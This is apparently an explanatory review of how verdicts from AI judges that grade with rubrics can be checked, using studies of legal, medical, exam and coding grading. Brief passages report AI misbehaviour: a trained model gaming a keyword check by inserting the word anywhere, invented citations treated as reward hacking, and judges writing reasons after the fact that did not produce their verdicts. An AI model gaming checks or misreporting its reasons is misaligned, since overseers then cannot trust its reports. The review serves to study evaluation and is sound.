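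Existence checks can also raise false alarms when the program searches an incomplete record. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked 54 legal citations missing from a sparse index and found that all were real. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample of references, partly because it couldn't distinguish invented works from works its databases didn't cover. Checking quotations from an essay avoids this problem if the program has the same complete text as the judge. It could still occur if the program searches a poor transcription of a handwritten exam.

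### Program output as evidence

For some criteria, a computed result is better evidence than a quotation. A word count, for example, can show that an answer stays under 200 words, which no quoted passage can do. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give a judge of AI answers a Python interpreter for such criteria, which include length limits, forbidden words and required formats. The judge may cite only output that the interpreter actually returned. If the evidence for a mandatory rule is insufficient, the criterion scores zero.

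The judge ran a program in 58.9% of the training examples that Liu and Wang collected. It chooses which criteria need one, so a reviewer should check whether a verdict on length rests on a count or on the judge's impression. A stored log makes that easy, because the reviewer can look for the cited output in it. The program can still measure the wrong thing, for example by counting a title that the limit was meant to exclude.

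Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the work differently when they grade AI answers to questions about images. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, a model extracts the value from the AI's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct value or the image, because it might copy the value or use the image to fill in something the answer left out. Yu and colleagues also forbid the model from reducing a complicated criterion to "true" for the program to confirm, because the program would then be checking the model's opinion instead of something in the answer.

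Executable rubrics grade answers without an AI judge. Dhole and colleagues use a model to translate each criterion into a Python function once, and the functions then score every answer. Anyone can rerun them and see which rule produced a score. The fastest programs took about 9 milliseconds per answer, compared with 1.7 seconds for an AI judge given the same criteria.

Dhole and colleagues tested how often the programs gave the better of two answers the higher score. On argument quality, the best programs did so for 91% of pairs and the AI judge for 76%. On helpfulness, the figures were 75% and 62%. On medical answers, they were 53% and 52%, when guessing would get about half right. These comparisons make the programs look somewhat better than they are, because each uses the best of nine versions.

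Code that anyone can inspect can still contain mistakes. One generated function set a maximum of 20 points, although its parts added up to 19. In the ibuprofen case, a function that searched for the word "kidney" would correctly mark criterion 2 as not met. But it would also pass an answer stating that ibuprofen can't harm the kidneys, and a model trained against it could learn to insert the word anywhere. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge the risk of gaming but didn't test whether people find the programs easy to understand.

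## Checking that the evidence supports the verdict

If the judge in the ibuprofen report copies the note-keeping sentence exactly, verdict 3 passes the existence check but is still a false pass. Catching that error requires a support check, which tests whether real evidence justifies the verdict.

### What counts as support

Evidence supports a verdict if a careful reader who knows the criterion, and accepts that the evidence is real, would have enough reason to reach the same verdict. Whether the evidence gives enough reason depends on how much the reader may infer beyond its literal words. For example, Verdict 1 cites a sentence that begins "Ibuprofen can make it less effective". The reader has to infer from the previous sentence that "it" means lisinopril, but few people would call the verdict unsupported.

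*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study of grading AI answers to medical and scientific questions, tried two instructions for judges. Under the conservative instruction, judges were to count a requirement as met only if they could observe it directly in the answer. Under the permissive one, they could also accept requirements that the answer as a whole reasonably supported. The same quotation can support a verdict under one instruction but not the other, so a support check needs to use the same rule as the judge.

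### How support fails

Evidence can fail to support a verdict in at least five ways, which differ in how much text a checker has to read to notice the problem. All the examples are invented, and verdicts 3 and 4 come from the ibuprofen report.

| Failure | Example | What the checker must read |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | Verdict 3 credits advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist, but quotes a sentence about keeping notes. | The criterion and the passage |
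| Partial support | A criterion requires an alternative painkiller and its maximum dose. The quotation names paracetamol but gives no dose. | The criterion and the passage |
| Quotation out of context | An essay says, "Critics claimed that the treaty caused the war, but the dates rule this out." The judge quotes "the treaty caused the war". | The surrounding text |
| Contrary evidence left out | An answer advises asking a pharmacist, then says later that there is no need to. The judge quotes only the first sentence. | The whole work |
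| False claim of absence | Verdict 4 states that the answer names no other painkiller, but its last sentence recommends paracetamol. | The whole work |

A verdict can also be right when its evidence fails the support check. In the partial-support example, the judge might have read the maximum dose in the next paragraph but not quoted it. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the work again. Reversing the verdict automatically would create new errors.

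### Real sources that don't license a claim

Even reading the whole work won't reveal some support failures, because they depend on facts outside it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, describe this problem in AI-written legal answers. They say a source warrants a legal claim only if it exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current, and has the legal status the answer gives it.

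In their main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An AI system says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day limit for appeals in ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

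Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on six legal questions, writing three short answers to each by hand. For each question, one answer simply applied a default rule or assumption. These six answers were all on topic and none named an invented source, but only one was fully warranted. The pilot shows that people can tell such failures apart from invented citations, but it can't show how common the failures are because the questions were chosen to provoke them.

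When a criterion concerns accuracy, a quotation from the answer is not enough to support an AI judge's verdict. Suppose a rubric requires the correct appeal deadline, and the judge marks that criterion as met and quotes "you have 30 days". The quotation shows which deadline the answer gives, but whether it is correct depends on the facts of the case and the current rule. The report should cite those too, or a reference answer that contains them.

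### Automatic support checks

The simplest automatic check uses an entailment model, which classifies a passage as implying a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. To check verdict 3, a program would turn the criterion into a statement, "The answer advises the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist," and pair it with the note-keeping sentence. The model should classify the sentence as doing neither, and the program would then flag the verdict.

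Entailment works best when the criterion and the passage are about the same plain fact. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that checking legal support takes more than entailment, because rules interact with definitions, exceptions and the facts of the case.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job with more detailed instructions. It is given only the criterion and the passage, so the first judge's verdict and reasons can't influence it. It can check each part of a criterion separately and follow the rubric's conventions. For example, under the judges' instructions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a criterion with the words "such as" doesn't require every example on its list. An answer that warns only of cramps can therefore meet a criterion about side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". A checker without this convention would wrongly report a failure.

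With so little text, the checker might reject verdict 1 because the passage doesn't show what "it" refers to, and would accept the misleading quotation about the treaty. Adding a few sentences on either side of the passage helps with both problems, but not with contrary evidence several pages away.

A second model can read the whole work and look for the strongest passage against the verdict. If the verdict is "met", it looks for text that contradicts or withdraws what the judge quoted, and if "not met", for text that meets the criterion. For verdict 4, it should return the sentence about paracetamol. A program can confirm that the sentence exists, and a person can read it and decide whether it overturns the verdict. Finding no such passage is weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because the second model may have missed it too.

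If all these checks worked perfectly, they would correct the ibuprofen grade. The existence check has already lowered the score from 8 to 5. The passage check would remove 2 more points for verdict 3, and the search would restore 1 point for paracetamol, leaving the correct score of 4.

### Explanations that match wrong verdicts

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, as an auditor to check whether the judge's explanation fits its verdict. This can catch a judge that explains why a criterion is not met and then marks it as met. The auditor also receives the AI answer and the criterion, and it treats an explanation as inconsistent if it is too vague to support a verdict.

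The study compared ways of asking for verdicts in eight settings, which combined two answering models, two judges and two subjects. Explanations matched true-or-false verdicts more often than scores from 0 to 10 in seven of the eight settings. But the auditor had different instructions for scores, which may account for some of the gap. Explanations also matched more often when the judge gave its verdict first and explained it afterwards, again in seven of the eight settings. Asking for verdicts on all criteria at once made the smaller judge much less consistent but had mixed effects on the larger one.

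A verdict can be consistent with its stated reason and still be wrong. In verdict 4, the criterion is marked as not met on the grounds that the answer names no other painkiller, but the answer does name one. In verdict 2, the warning about kidney damage would justify "met" if it were in the answer, but it was invented. Of the three wrong verdicts in the report, only verdict 3 has a reason that doesn't support it.

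In the study, judges that gave the verdict first had more consistent explanations than judges that explained first, but they also gave credit more readily. They agreed with the reference verdicts more often where an answer deserved credit, and less often where it didn't. A developer who looked only at consistency would have missed the extra undeserved credit.

The reference verdicts also have a weakness, since they came from a majority vote of three stronger models rather than from people. The study therefore measured accuracy against other AI judges. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the model that audited the explanations.

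*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to compare a model's verdict on a piece of code with the explanation for it, and to label the pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear. GPT-4o is instructed not to judge whether the code is correct, so the label covers only whether the explanation matches the verdict.

### What experts find

People who know the subject can check a verdict against the work itself. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinReasoning* for a Chinese-language benchmark that tests AI models on financial research. Two AI judges, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, scored the models' answers. Two financial experts with five to ten years of experience each then reviewed a 20% sample of the judges' output, made up of 10% from each judge.

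The experts saw the question, a reference answer, the model's answer, the rubric and the judge's output. They labelled each output valid or invalid, partly by whether its reasoning was based on what the model's answer contained. A judge that invented a flaw or relied on generic praise would fail this test. The experts also considered whether the judge followed the rubric, could tell good answers from bad ones, and gave a specific explanation.

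| Task | Outputs reviewed | Invalid, first expert | Invalid, second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and correcting errors in financial text | 6,840 | 495 (7.2%) | 464 (6.8%) |
| Writing financial analysis | 4,560 | 596 (13.1%) | 677 (14.8%) |

Judges were about twice as likely to fail on open-ended analysis as on error correction. The figures don't show how many failures were due to poor evidence, because a single label covered every fault. They may also leave out smaller problems with how well the evidence supported the verdict, since an output counted as valid if it was broadly consistent with the rubric and the expert's own view.

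Zhu and colleagues report good agreement between the experts, with a kappa of 0.79 on error correction and 0.76 on analysis. The 0.79 doesn't match the 6,552 agreements they list, which would give a kappa of about 0.68. The count may be a misprint, because 6,652 agreements would give 0.79.

In a study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, rating the evidence separately. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and others from three AI models released in late 2025. Each AI criticism resembled a criterion-level verdict, with a claim about the paper and quotations to support it, although the work under review was published science rather than AI output or student work.

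The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, and it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether its evidence was sufficient. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Evidence rated sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% |
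| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 89.7% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct less often than the top-rated human's, by 6 to 10 percentage points, yet two of the AI reviewers had better ratings for evidence. This is possible because the scientists did not rate the evidence for criticisms they had already judged incorrect. GPT-5.2's 97.1% therefore means that it usually supported its correct and relevant points well. The figure does not measure how convincing the quotations looked when GPT-5.2 was wrong.

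Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly criticized a paper on future air quality for ignoring a known bias in climate models. The criticism looked convincing because it quoted a genuine, relevant sentence about how the researchers had calculated pollution levels, but lines 489 to 496 of the paper describe a calibration that deals with the bias. Of the 260 comments that scientists made about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 37 were about false claims like this one that something was missing. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the models losing track of details when summarizing long material, which suggests that searching the paper again for each supposedly missing item could catch some of them.

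The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. An expert agreed that the details were missing but explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep them internally and aren't expected to publish them. As with the 30-day appeal rule, the evidence was accurate but didn't support the conclusion, because of a fact that wasn't in the text.

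Expert checks are slow, and experts don't always agree. The scientists spent 469 hours, or roughly seven minutes per rating, including the time to understand each paper. Guan's annotators checked each located citation in seconds. When two scientists rated the same evidence, they agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Nearly all the evidence passed, so most of that agreement could have been chance, and the two scientists often disagreed about which evidence was insufficient.

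### Does a second model repeat the first one's mistakes?

Experts are expensive, so another AI model will do most support checks. This helps only if the checker catches errors that the first judge missed. Suppose a judge issues 20 unsupported "met" verdicts, and the checker normally catches 80% of such errors. It would catch 16 and leave 4. But if 10 of the errors come from passages that mislead both models, the checker might catch only 2 of those and 8 of the other 10. That would leave 10 unsupported verdicts that both models had approved.

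Citing earlier audits of legal AI tools, Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges share the weaknesses of the legal AI systems they evaluate. They recommend that experts confirm any label on a high-risk matter such as a filing deadline.

Two AI reviewers are more likely than two human reviewers to make the same criticism. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers and estimated that both made the same point about 21% of the time for two AI reviewers and about 3% of the time for two humans. The shared points include correct ones, so this isn't a rate of shared mistakes, but a second AI reviewer still adds less independent scrutiny than a second person would.

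Kim and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace the scientists in rating criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time and on evidence 85.6% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% and 88.0% of the time. Agreement is a poor test here because the approval rates were so high. If both scientists approved at similar rates, their published kappa values imply that they rated about 89% of the criticisms correct and about 93% of the evidence sufficient. A checker that approved everything would then have matched their ratings at least as often as Claude did.

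In another experiment, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three AI judges rate AI-written explanations of why a request had been denied. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations whose advice would get the request approved from those whose advice would fail. The probability that a judge rated a randomly chosen explanation with working advice above one with failing advice (the AUROC) was between 0.56 and 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

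The same judges did much better when asked whether following the advice would work. GPT-6 Luna's AUROC rose to 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B's to 0.92, though Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. Excluding explanations a judge had written itself made almost no difference, so the leniency didn't come from judges favouring their own work. The wording of the question mattered much more, which suggests that for verdict 3, a checker should be asked "Does this sentence tell the patient to consult a doctor or pharmacist?" instead of "Is this verdict well supported?"

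Using a different model as the checker may still help, because some judges favour models from their own family. In *FinReasoning*, DeepSeek-V3 gave noticeably higher scores to DeepSeek models than Qwen3-235B did. But the two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.94, even though the experts found many invalid outputs in the sample. Close agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that their individual verdicts are sound.

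Models can disagree with one another about whether evidence supports a verdict and still check it poorly. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages from European Court of Human Rights cases supported the outcome and were sufficient to explain it. The models often disagreed with one another about the same document, and their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4). The test covered only 30 documents, too few for a reliable estimate.

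A more direct way to test a checker is to give it known errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose testing legal AI systems on pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the opponent is a federal agency or a private company. The same method would work for support checkers. One item in a pair could quote "Ask your pharmacist before combining medicines" for criterion 3, and the other the sentence about keeping a note. A checker that accepts both would also have accepted verdict 3.

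## Which grading errors an itemized report shows and which it hides

A score can be right even when some of the verdicts behind it are wrong. For example, another judge might grade the ibuprofen answer correctly on criteria 3, 4 and 5, but mark the blood-pressure warning, which is in the answer, as not met, and the kidney warning, which is missing, as met. Those two criteria carry 3 points each, so the errors cancel out and the total is still the correct 4 out of 10. A reader who sees only the total has no reason to doubt it, but one who sees the separate verdicts can find out that the judge credited a kidney warning the answer never gave.

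### Errors that cancel

In a weighted sum, only the difference between the two kinds of error reaches the total:

error in the score = (points of false passes − points of false fails) ÷ total points available

If a judge makes two false passes and two false fails on a rubric of 20 one-point criteria, its total is correct even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Averaging scores over many pieces of work can hide even more errors, because a score that is too high for one piece offsets a score that is too low for another.

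*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which total scores hid a grading fault. The study adapted part of HealthBench, which tests AI answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. A translated criterion may still expect a foreign emergency number instead of Japan's 119, so Japanese physicians revised the rubrics. An AI judge then graded answers from 18 models under both versions. The average score changed by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models kept roughly the same ranking. Yet 17.7% of the verdicts on revised criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge simply graded again. The fault was in the translated rubric rather than the judge.

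Student exams show a similar effect. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, told AI judges to grade harshly and never give partial credit for code that doesn't run correctly. On a machine learning exam, this brought the totals of seven of 17 open-weight models closer to the human graders' average. Those models had been too generous, and the harsher grading offset that. The same instruction improved none of the 17 on a computer vision exam.

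Scores for separate questions also showed how the judges had failed. Under the harsh instruction, GLM-4-32B missed the human average on the computer vision exam by 9.66 points out of 35, and Gemma-3-27B missed it by 11.55. Someone choosing between the two by total error would have picked GLM-4-32B. But on the first question, GLM-4-32B gave zero to 273 of the 570 students, nearly half the class, while Gemma-3-27B gave no zeros.

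### How often individual verdicts are wrong

Researchers who test individual verdicts often use two measures that stop the commoner verdict from dominating. Balanced accuracy averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks not met. Macro F1 averages an F1 score for each verdict:

F1 = 2*c* ÷ (2*c* + *w* + *m*)

Here *c* is how often the judge gives that verdict correctly, *w* how often it gives it wrongly, and *m* how often it should have given it but didn't. The teacher and AI judge in the earlier example agreed on 85 of 100 criteria. If the teacher is right on all 100, the judge's balanced accuracy is 64% and its macro F1 is 0.66, because it marked only 5 of the 15 unmet criteria as unmet.

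*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of current models. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 verdicts on long research reports and on step-by-step records of AI systems that edit code and run tools. Two groups of people labelled every item separately, and the researchers settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

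*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive language models on students' chemistry answers, HealthBench replies and seven other sets of graded text. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the main result of HealthBench's own check of its judge. *PaperBench* (2025), which asks AI systems to reproduce machine learning papers, tested its judge on hand-graded attempts at five papers.

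| Work graded | Judge | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research reports (Peng and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of 18 | Two groups of labellers, disagreements settled | 94.7% balanced accuracy |
| AI coding records (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, the best of 18 | Same | 89.4% balanced accuracy |
| AI health answers (HealthBench) | GPT-4.1 | Physicians | Macro F1 of 0.709 |
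| AI reproductions of papers (*PaperBench*) | o3-mini | One set of human grades | Macro F1 of 0.83 |
| Students' chemistry answers (Rao and Callison-Burch) | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Teaching assistant | 77.8%, 76.1% and 79.2% accuracy |
| AI health answers (Rao and Callison-Burch) | The same three models | Majority of physicians | 70.4%, 79.6% and 76.4% accuracy |

The rows use different measures and references, so they don't rank the judges. The *PaperBench* and HealthBench checks also used models that are now old.

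In RuVerBench, the best AI judges did about as well as people. When Peng and colleagues compared the human labels with the final labels, the human labels scored 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding. The benchmark leaves out criteria that are subjective, ambiguous or impossible to settle from the available evidence, so judges may make more errors on an ordinary rubric.

Even at these accuracies, many itemized reports contain a mistake. If each verdict had this chance of being right and errors were independent, an itemized report with ten verdicts would contain at least one error about 42% of the time when grading research reports and 67% of the time when grading coding.

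Judges do much worse when a criterion has several levels instead of two. On essays by English learners, the three language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested chose the same level as the human label 14% to 30% of the time. A human rater matched the average of the other raters, rounded to a level, 51% of the time. The judges rarely gave the top two levels, which made up 36% of the human labels.

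### One criterion at a time or all together

Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more, but it might help the judge focus and prevent a halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch tested language models both ways and compared them with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from theirs in 8 of 27 comparisons when the language models judged one criterion at a time, and in 7 of 27 when they judged the whole rubric at once. Jev's verdicts were the same in both sets of comparisons, so the language models were probably about equally accurate either way.

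Peng and colleagues also found that grouping criteria made small and mixed differences on research reports. But on coding records, every model they tested became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Length may explain the contrast, since the coding records averaged 49,400 tokens and the research reports 7,100. The longest text in Rao and Callison-Burch's seven sets with graded levels had 1,114 words.

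Dev and colleagues tried splitting criteria into weighted parts. They also tried giving the judge a list of items to look for, but found that this had no consistent advantage over a single rubric.

### Handwritten calculus

A large study of student work shows how different grading can look when someone checks the reasoning as well as the score. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, graded calculus quizzes from nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed each handwritten solution, then graded the transcription and wrote feedback. For most questions it applied two rubrics, one with a fixed list of steps and one that allowed for unusual methods, and the system kept the higher score. The teaching assistants' grades remained official.

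More than 20 reviewers, from advanced high school students to graduate students, examined 3,851 of the AI's evaluations. They gave their own scores using the same rubrics, and separately judged whether the AI had followed the rubric and given accurate feedback.

| What the reviewers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Transcription | 87.64% acceptable, 12.36% problematic |
| Score | Over 90% within one point of the reviewer's |
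| Evaluation | 79.79% correct, 9.55% acceptable, 10.67% incorrect |

A one-point margin is generous, because some of the questions were worth only 3 or 4 points. About 411 evaluations were incorrect, but fewer than 386 scores can have been more than a point away, so at least 25 incorrect evaluations came with a score inside the margin. The published figures are also consistent with many more such cases.

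Apart from bad transcriptions, Yu and colleagues found two main kinds of mistake. The AI penalized valid methods that the rubric didn't list, which lowered scores, and it accepted wrong reasoning that followed the familiar steps, which raised them. The differences between the AI's scores and the reviewers' were spread about evenly around zero, so their average would have revealed very little.

Itemized feedback can expose some grading errors. In one case, a student summed an infinite series correctly but wrote some of the steps in a confusing way. Under the fixed rubric, the AI gave 2 points out of 3, taking off half a point for unclear indexing and half a point for not simplifying the result or justifying a limit. Under the flexible rubric, it gave all 3 points, as the teaching assistant had. A teacher who read the first evaluation could see which deductions to reconsider.

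The second kind of error is harder to spot because the judge's quotation can be real and relevant. Another student named the alternating series test but concluded that the series diverges, when the test shows that it converges. A judge could quote that line as evidence that the student used the right test.

### Yes-or-no questions in engineering

Chen, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, sorted an AI judge's mistakes by cause. They turned the rubrics for 15 electrical engineering problems into 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a student had correctly proved a property of a system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them for 50 student submissions and gave a short reason for each answer. Two of the researchers, who taught the course, answered the same questions separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

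Claude matched the agreed answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the more experienced teacher's first answers and 86.8% for the newer teacher's. This comparison favours the teachers because the agreed answers came from their own answers.

The published percentages fit 53 mismatches among 710 verdicts:

| Cause of the mismatch | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretation of the answer or criterion | 49.1% | 26 |
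| Simple oversight by the AI | 22.7% | 12 |
| Valid method that the questions didn't anticipate | 13.2% | 7 |
| Failure to accept an equivalent expression | 7.5% | 4 |
| Mistake by the human graders | 7.5% | 4 |

The AI's error rate therefore depends on which rows count as errors. It is 7.5% with all five rows, 6.9% without the human mistakes, and 3.2% without the human mistakes or the differences of interpretation.

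Some of these mistakes are visible in the report. In one case, Claude wrote that a student's expression was equivalent to the required value and then marked it incorrect. In another, it counted *x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − *T*) as a notation error because textbooks usually write *x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* + *T*). Both equations mean that a signal repeats, so a teacher who read the reason could overrule the verdict without looking at the student's work. Other mistakes, such as overlooking a minus sign, leave nothing in the report that looks wrong.

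### What stays hidden

How much an itemized report reveals about a grading error depends on what a reader would need to notice it, whether or not the reader does.

| Error | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| The verdict contradicts its own reason | The report |
| The judge adds a requirement | The report and the rubric |
| A false pass rests on plausible evidence | The exact criterion, and often the surrounding text or knowledge of the subject |
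| The judge overlooks a passage | The whole work |
| The transcription is wrong | The original handwriting |
| Every judge makes the same mistake | A check by a person who knows the subject |

A false pass backed by plausible evidence is easy to miss on a quick look. Peng and colleagues give a condensed example from real coding work. A user asks an AI assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention that rule. It refuses, but tells the user about the rule. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, and the judge passes it because it refused to reveal the secret. The refusal is in the record, but it doesn't show that the assistant kept its instructions hidden, and the same reply disclosed one of them.

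Peng and colleagues reviewed the mistakes of leading models and found that judges often accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, which produces false passes. Judges also demanded things the criterion didn't require, which produces false fails. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. On research reports, however, GPT-5.4 was among the more lenient judges. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model that is strict on one kind of work will produce few false passes on another.

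A judge can also miss evidence that it was never shown. *PaperBench* submissions are often too long for the judge to read in full, so it ranks the files by relevance and sees only the top ten. If the code that meets a criterion is in the eleventh file, the judge may reasonably mark the criterion as not met. A reviewer could spot this problem from a list of the files the judge saw, but not from a reason such as "no such code was found".

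Transcription can remove a student's mistake before grading starts. In the calculus study, GPT-4.1-mini changed a student's "3 + 2 = 6" to "3 + 2 = 5" in one of three test runs without an instruction to leave errors alone. A judge using that transcription would be grading correct arithmetic, and an existence check against it would pass. With the instruction, unwanted corrections affected fewer than 2% of samples.

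Hisada and colleagues note that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated. If no criterion covers a fault, there is no verdict on it for a reviewer to check.

### When judges make the same mistake

Comparing two judges' verdicts exposes an error only if the judges disagree. To test how often judges disagree, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident from each of seven sets of graded text and checked what the three language models had answered on the same 84 items. In 242 of 252 cases (96.0%), the language model had given the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched. For Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, 86.5% matched, against an expected 48%.

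Larger models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, so using a larger judge didn't solve the problem. Taking the median of several judges' verdicts never reliably beat the most accurate single judge. Jev's confident errors are an extreme sample, though. Across all of Jev's errors on the seven sets, the language models repeated them 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected.

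Peng and colleagues found a more hopeful result with RuVerBench, where the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either judge, two equally accurate judges would share about 28% of their errors on reports and 34% on coding. Disagreement would then expose roughly two thirds of each judge's mistakes. The judges still share more mistakes than chance would produce, since independent errors would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding at these judges' error rates.

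The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Peng and colleagues removed unclear criteria and counted all errors on yes-or-no questions. Rao and Callison-Burch's 84 items came from text graded mostly on scales with several levels. Seventy-two of those items had multiple human raters, who disagreed on 62 of them. Some of the judges' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that differed from the majority vote.

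More agreement among judges isn't necessarily progress. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the rubrics of three benchmarks without seeing the human labels. The five AI judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

### When human graders disagree

Every error rate above treats some human answer as correct. On HealthBench, where most cases were judged by two physicians, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. When physicians disagree on a case, a judge that disagrees with one of them may well agree with another.

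Most of this disagreement depended on the particular case, so replacing a few harsh physicians or rewriting a few bad criteria would leave most of it in place. Individual physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Physicians usually agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases could therefore settle some disputes, though these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation.

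Human graders also disagree about student work. In the calculus study, two reviewers using the same rubric gave identical scores on only about 45% of 171 answers. On the computer vision exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, and the averages for individual pairs ranged from 0.85 to 3.55. AI judges can also look better on a task simply because people disagree less about it. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that AI judges agreed with people more where people agreed with one another, both on student essays and on AI answers.

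One way to turn conflicting human answers into a single reference is to take the majority verdict, as *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does with three senior physicians. The benchmark also scores each physician against the other two, with a fourth deciding when those two disagree. The AI judge has to perform within the physicians' range rather than match the majority perfectly.

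Small choices in building the reference labels can change a judge's measured bias. For the English learners' essays, Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the human ratings and rounded halves up, which affected nearly 47% of the labels. Against those labels, the Decider graded almost half a level too low on average. When they rounded halves down instead, its average bias disappeared, even though its verdicts were the same.

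The reference labels used to check a judge can also be wrong. *RubricEval* (2026) tests judges against labels produced by AI models, which matched human labels on 85% of a sample of 160, so when a judge's verdict differs from a label, the label may be wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted a false claim and tested whether judges flagged answers that repeated it. Some apparent false alarms were correct, because the answer avoided the planted claim but contained a different error.

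Itemized reports can help people identify what kind of disagreement they have. One calculus question asked for the local maximum values of *x*/(*x*² + 9). The student made algebraic mistakes in the derivative, found one of the two critical points and never calculated the maximum. The AI gave 5 points: 3 for the derivative, 1 for the critical point and 1 for identifying the maximum without justification. The teaching assistant gave 2, using a rubric with only a few broad score bands. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible because the rubrics give different credit for partial work. The instructor can settle the disagreement by deciding how many points a flawed derivative should earn.

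## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In the ibuprofen report, verdict 1 is right and its quotation supports it. Suppose the judge had also seen a note naming a pharmacist as the answer's author, and would have marked the criterion as not met without it. The verdict would still be right and the quotation would still pass the existence and support checks, but the report would not show that the verdict depended on the note.

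A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) contrasts this with a plausible reason, which only has to convince the reader. Checking the evidence shows that a good reason for the verdict exists, but the judge may have relied on something else. A reason that matches its verdict may also be unfaithful, because a judge can decide first and then write a reason to fit.

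### Cues that go unmentioned

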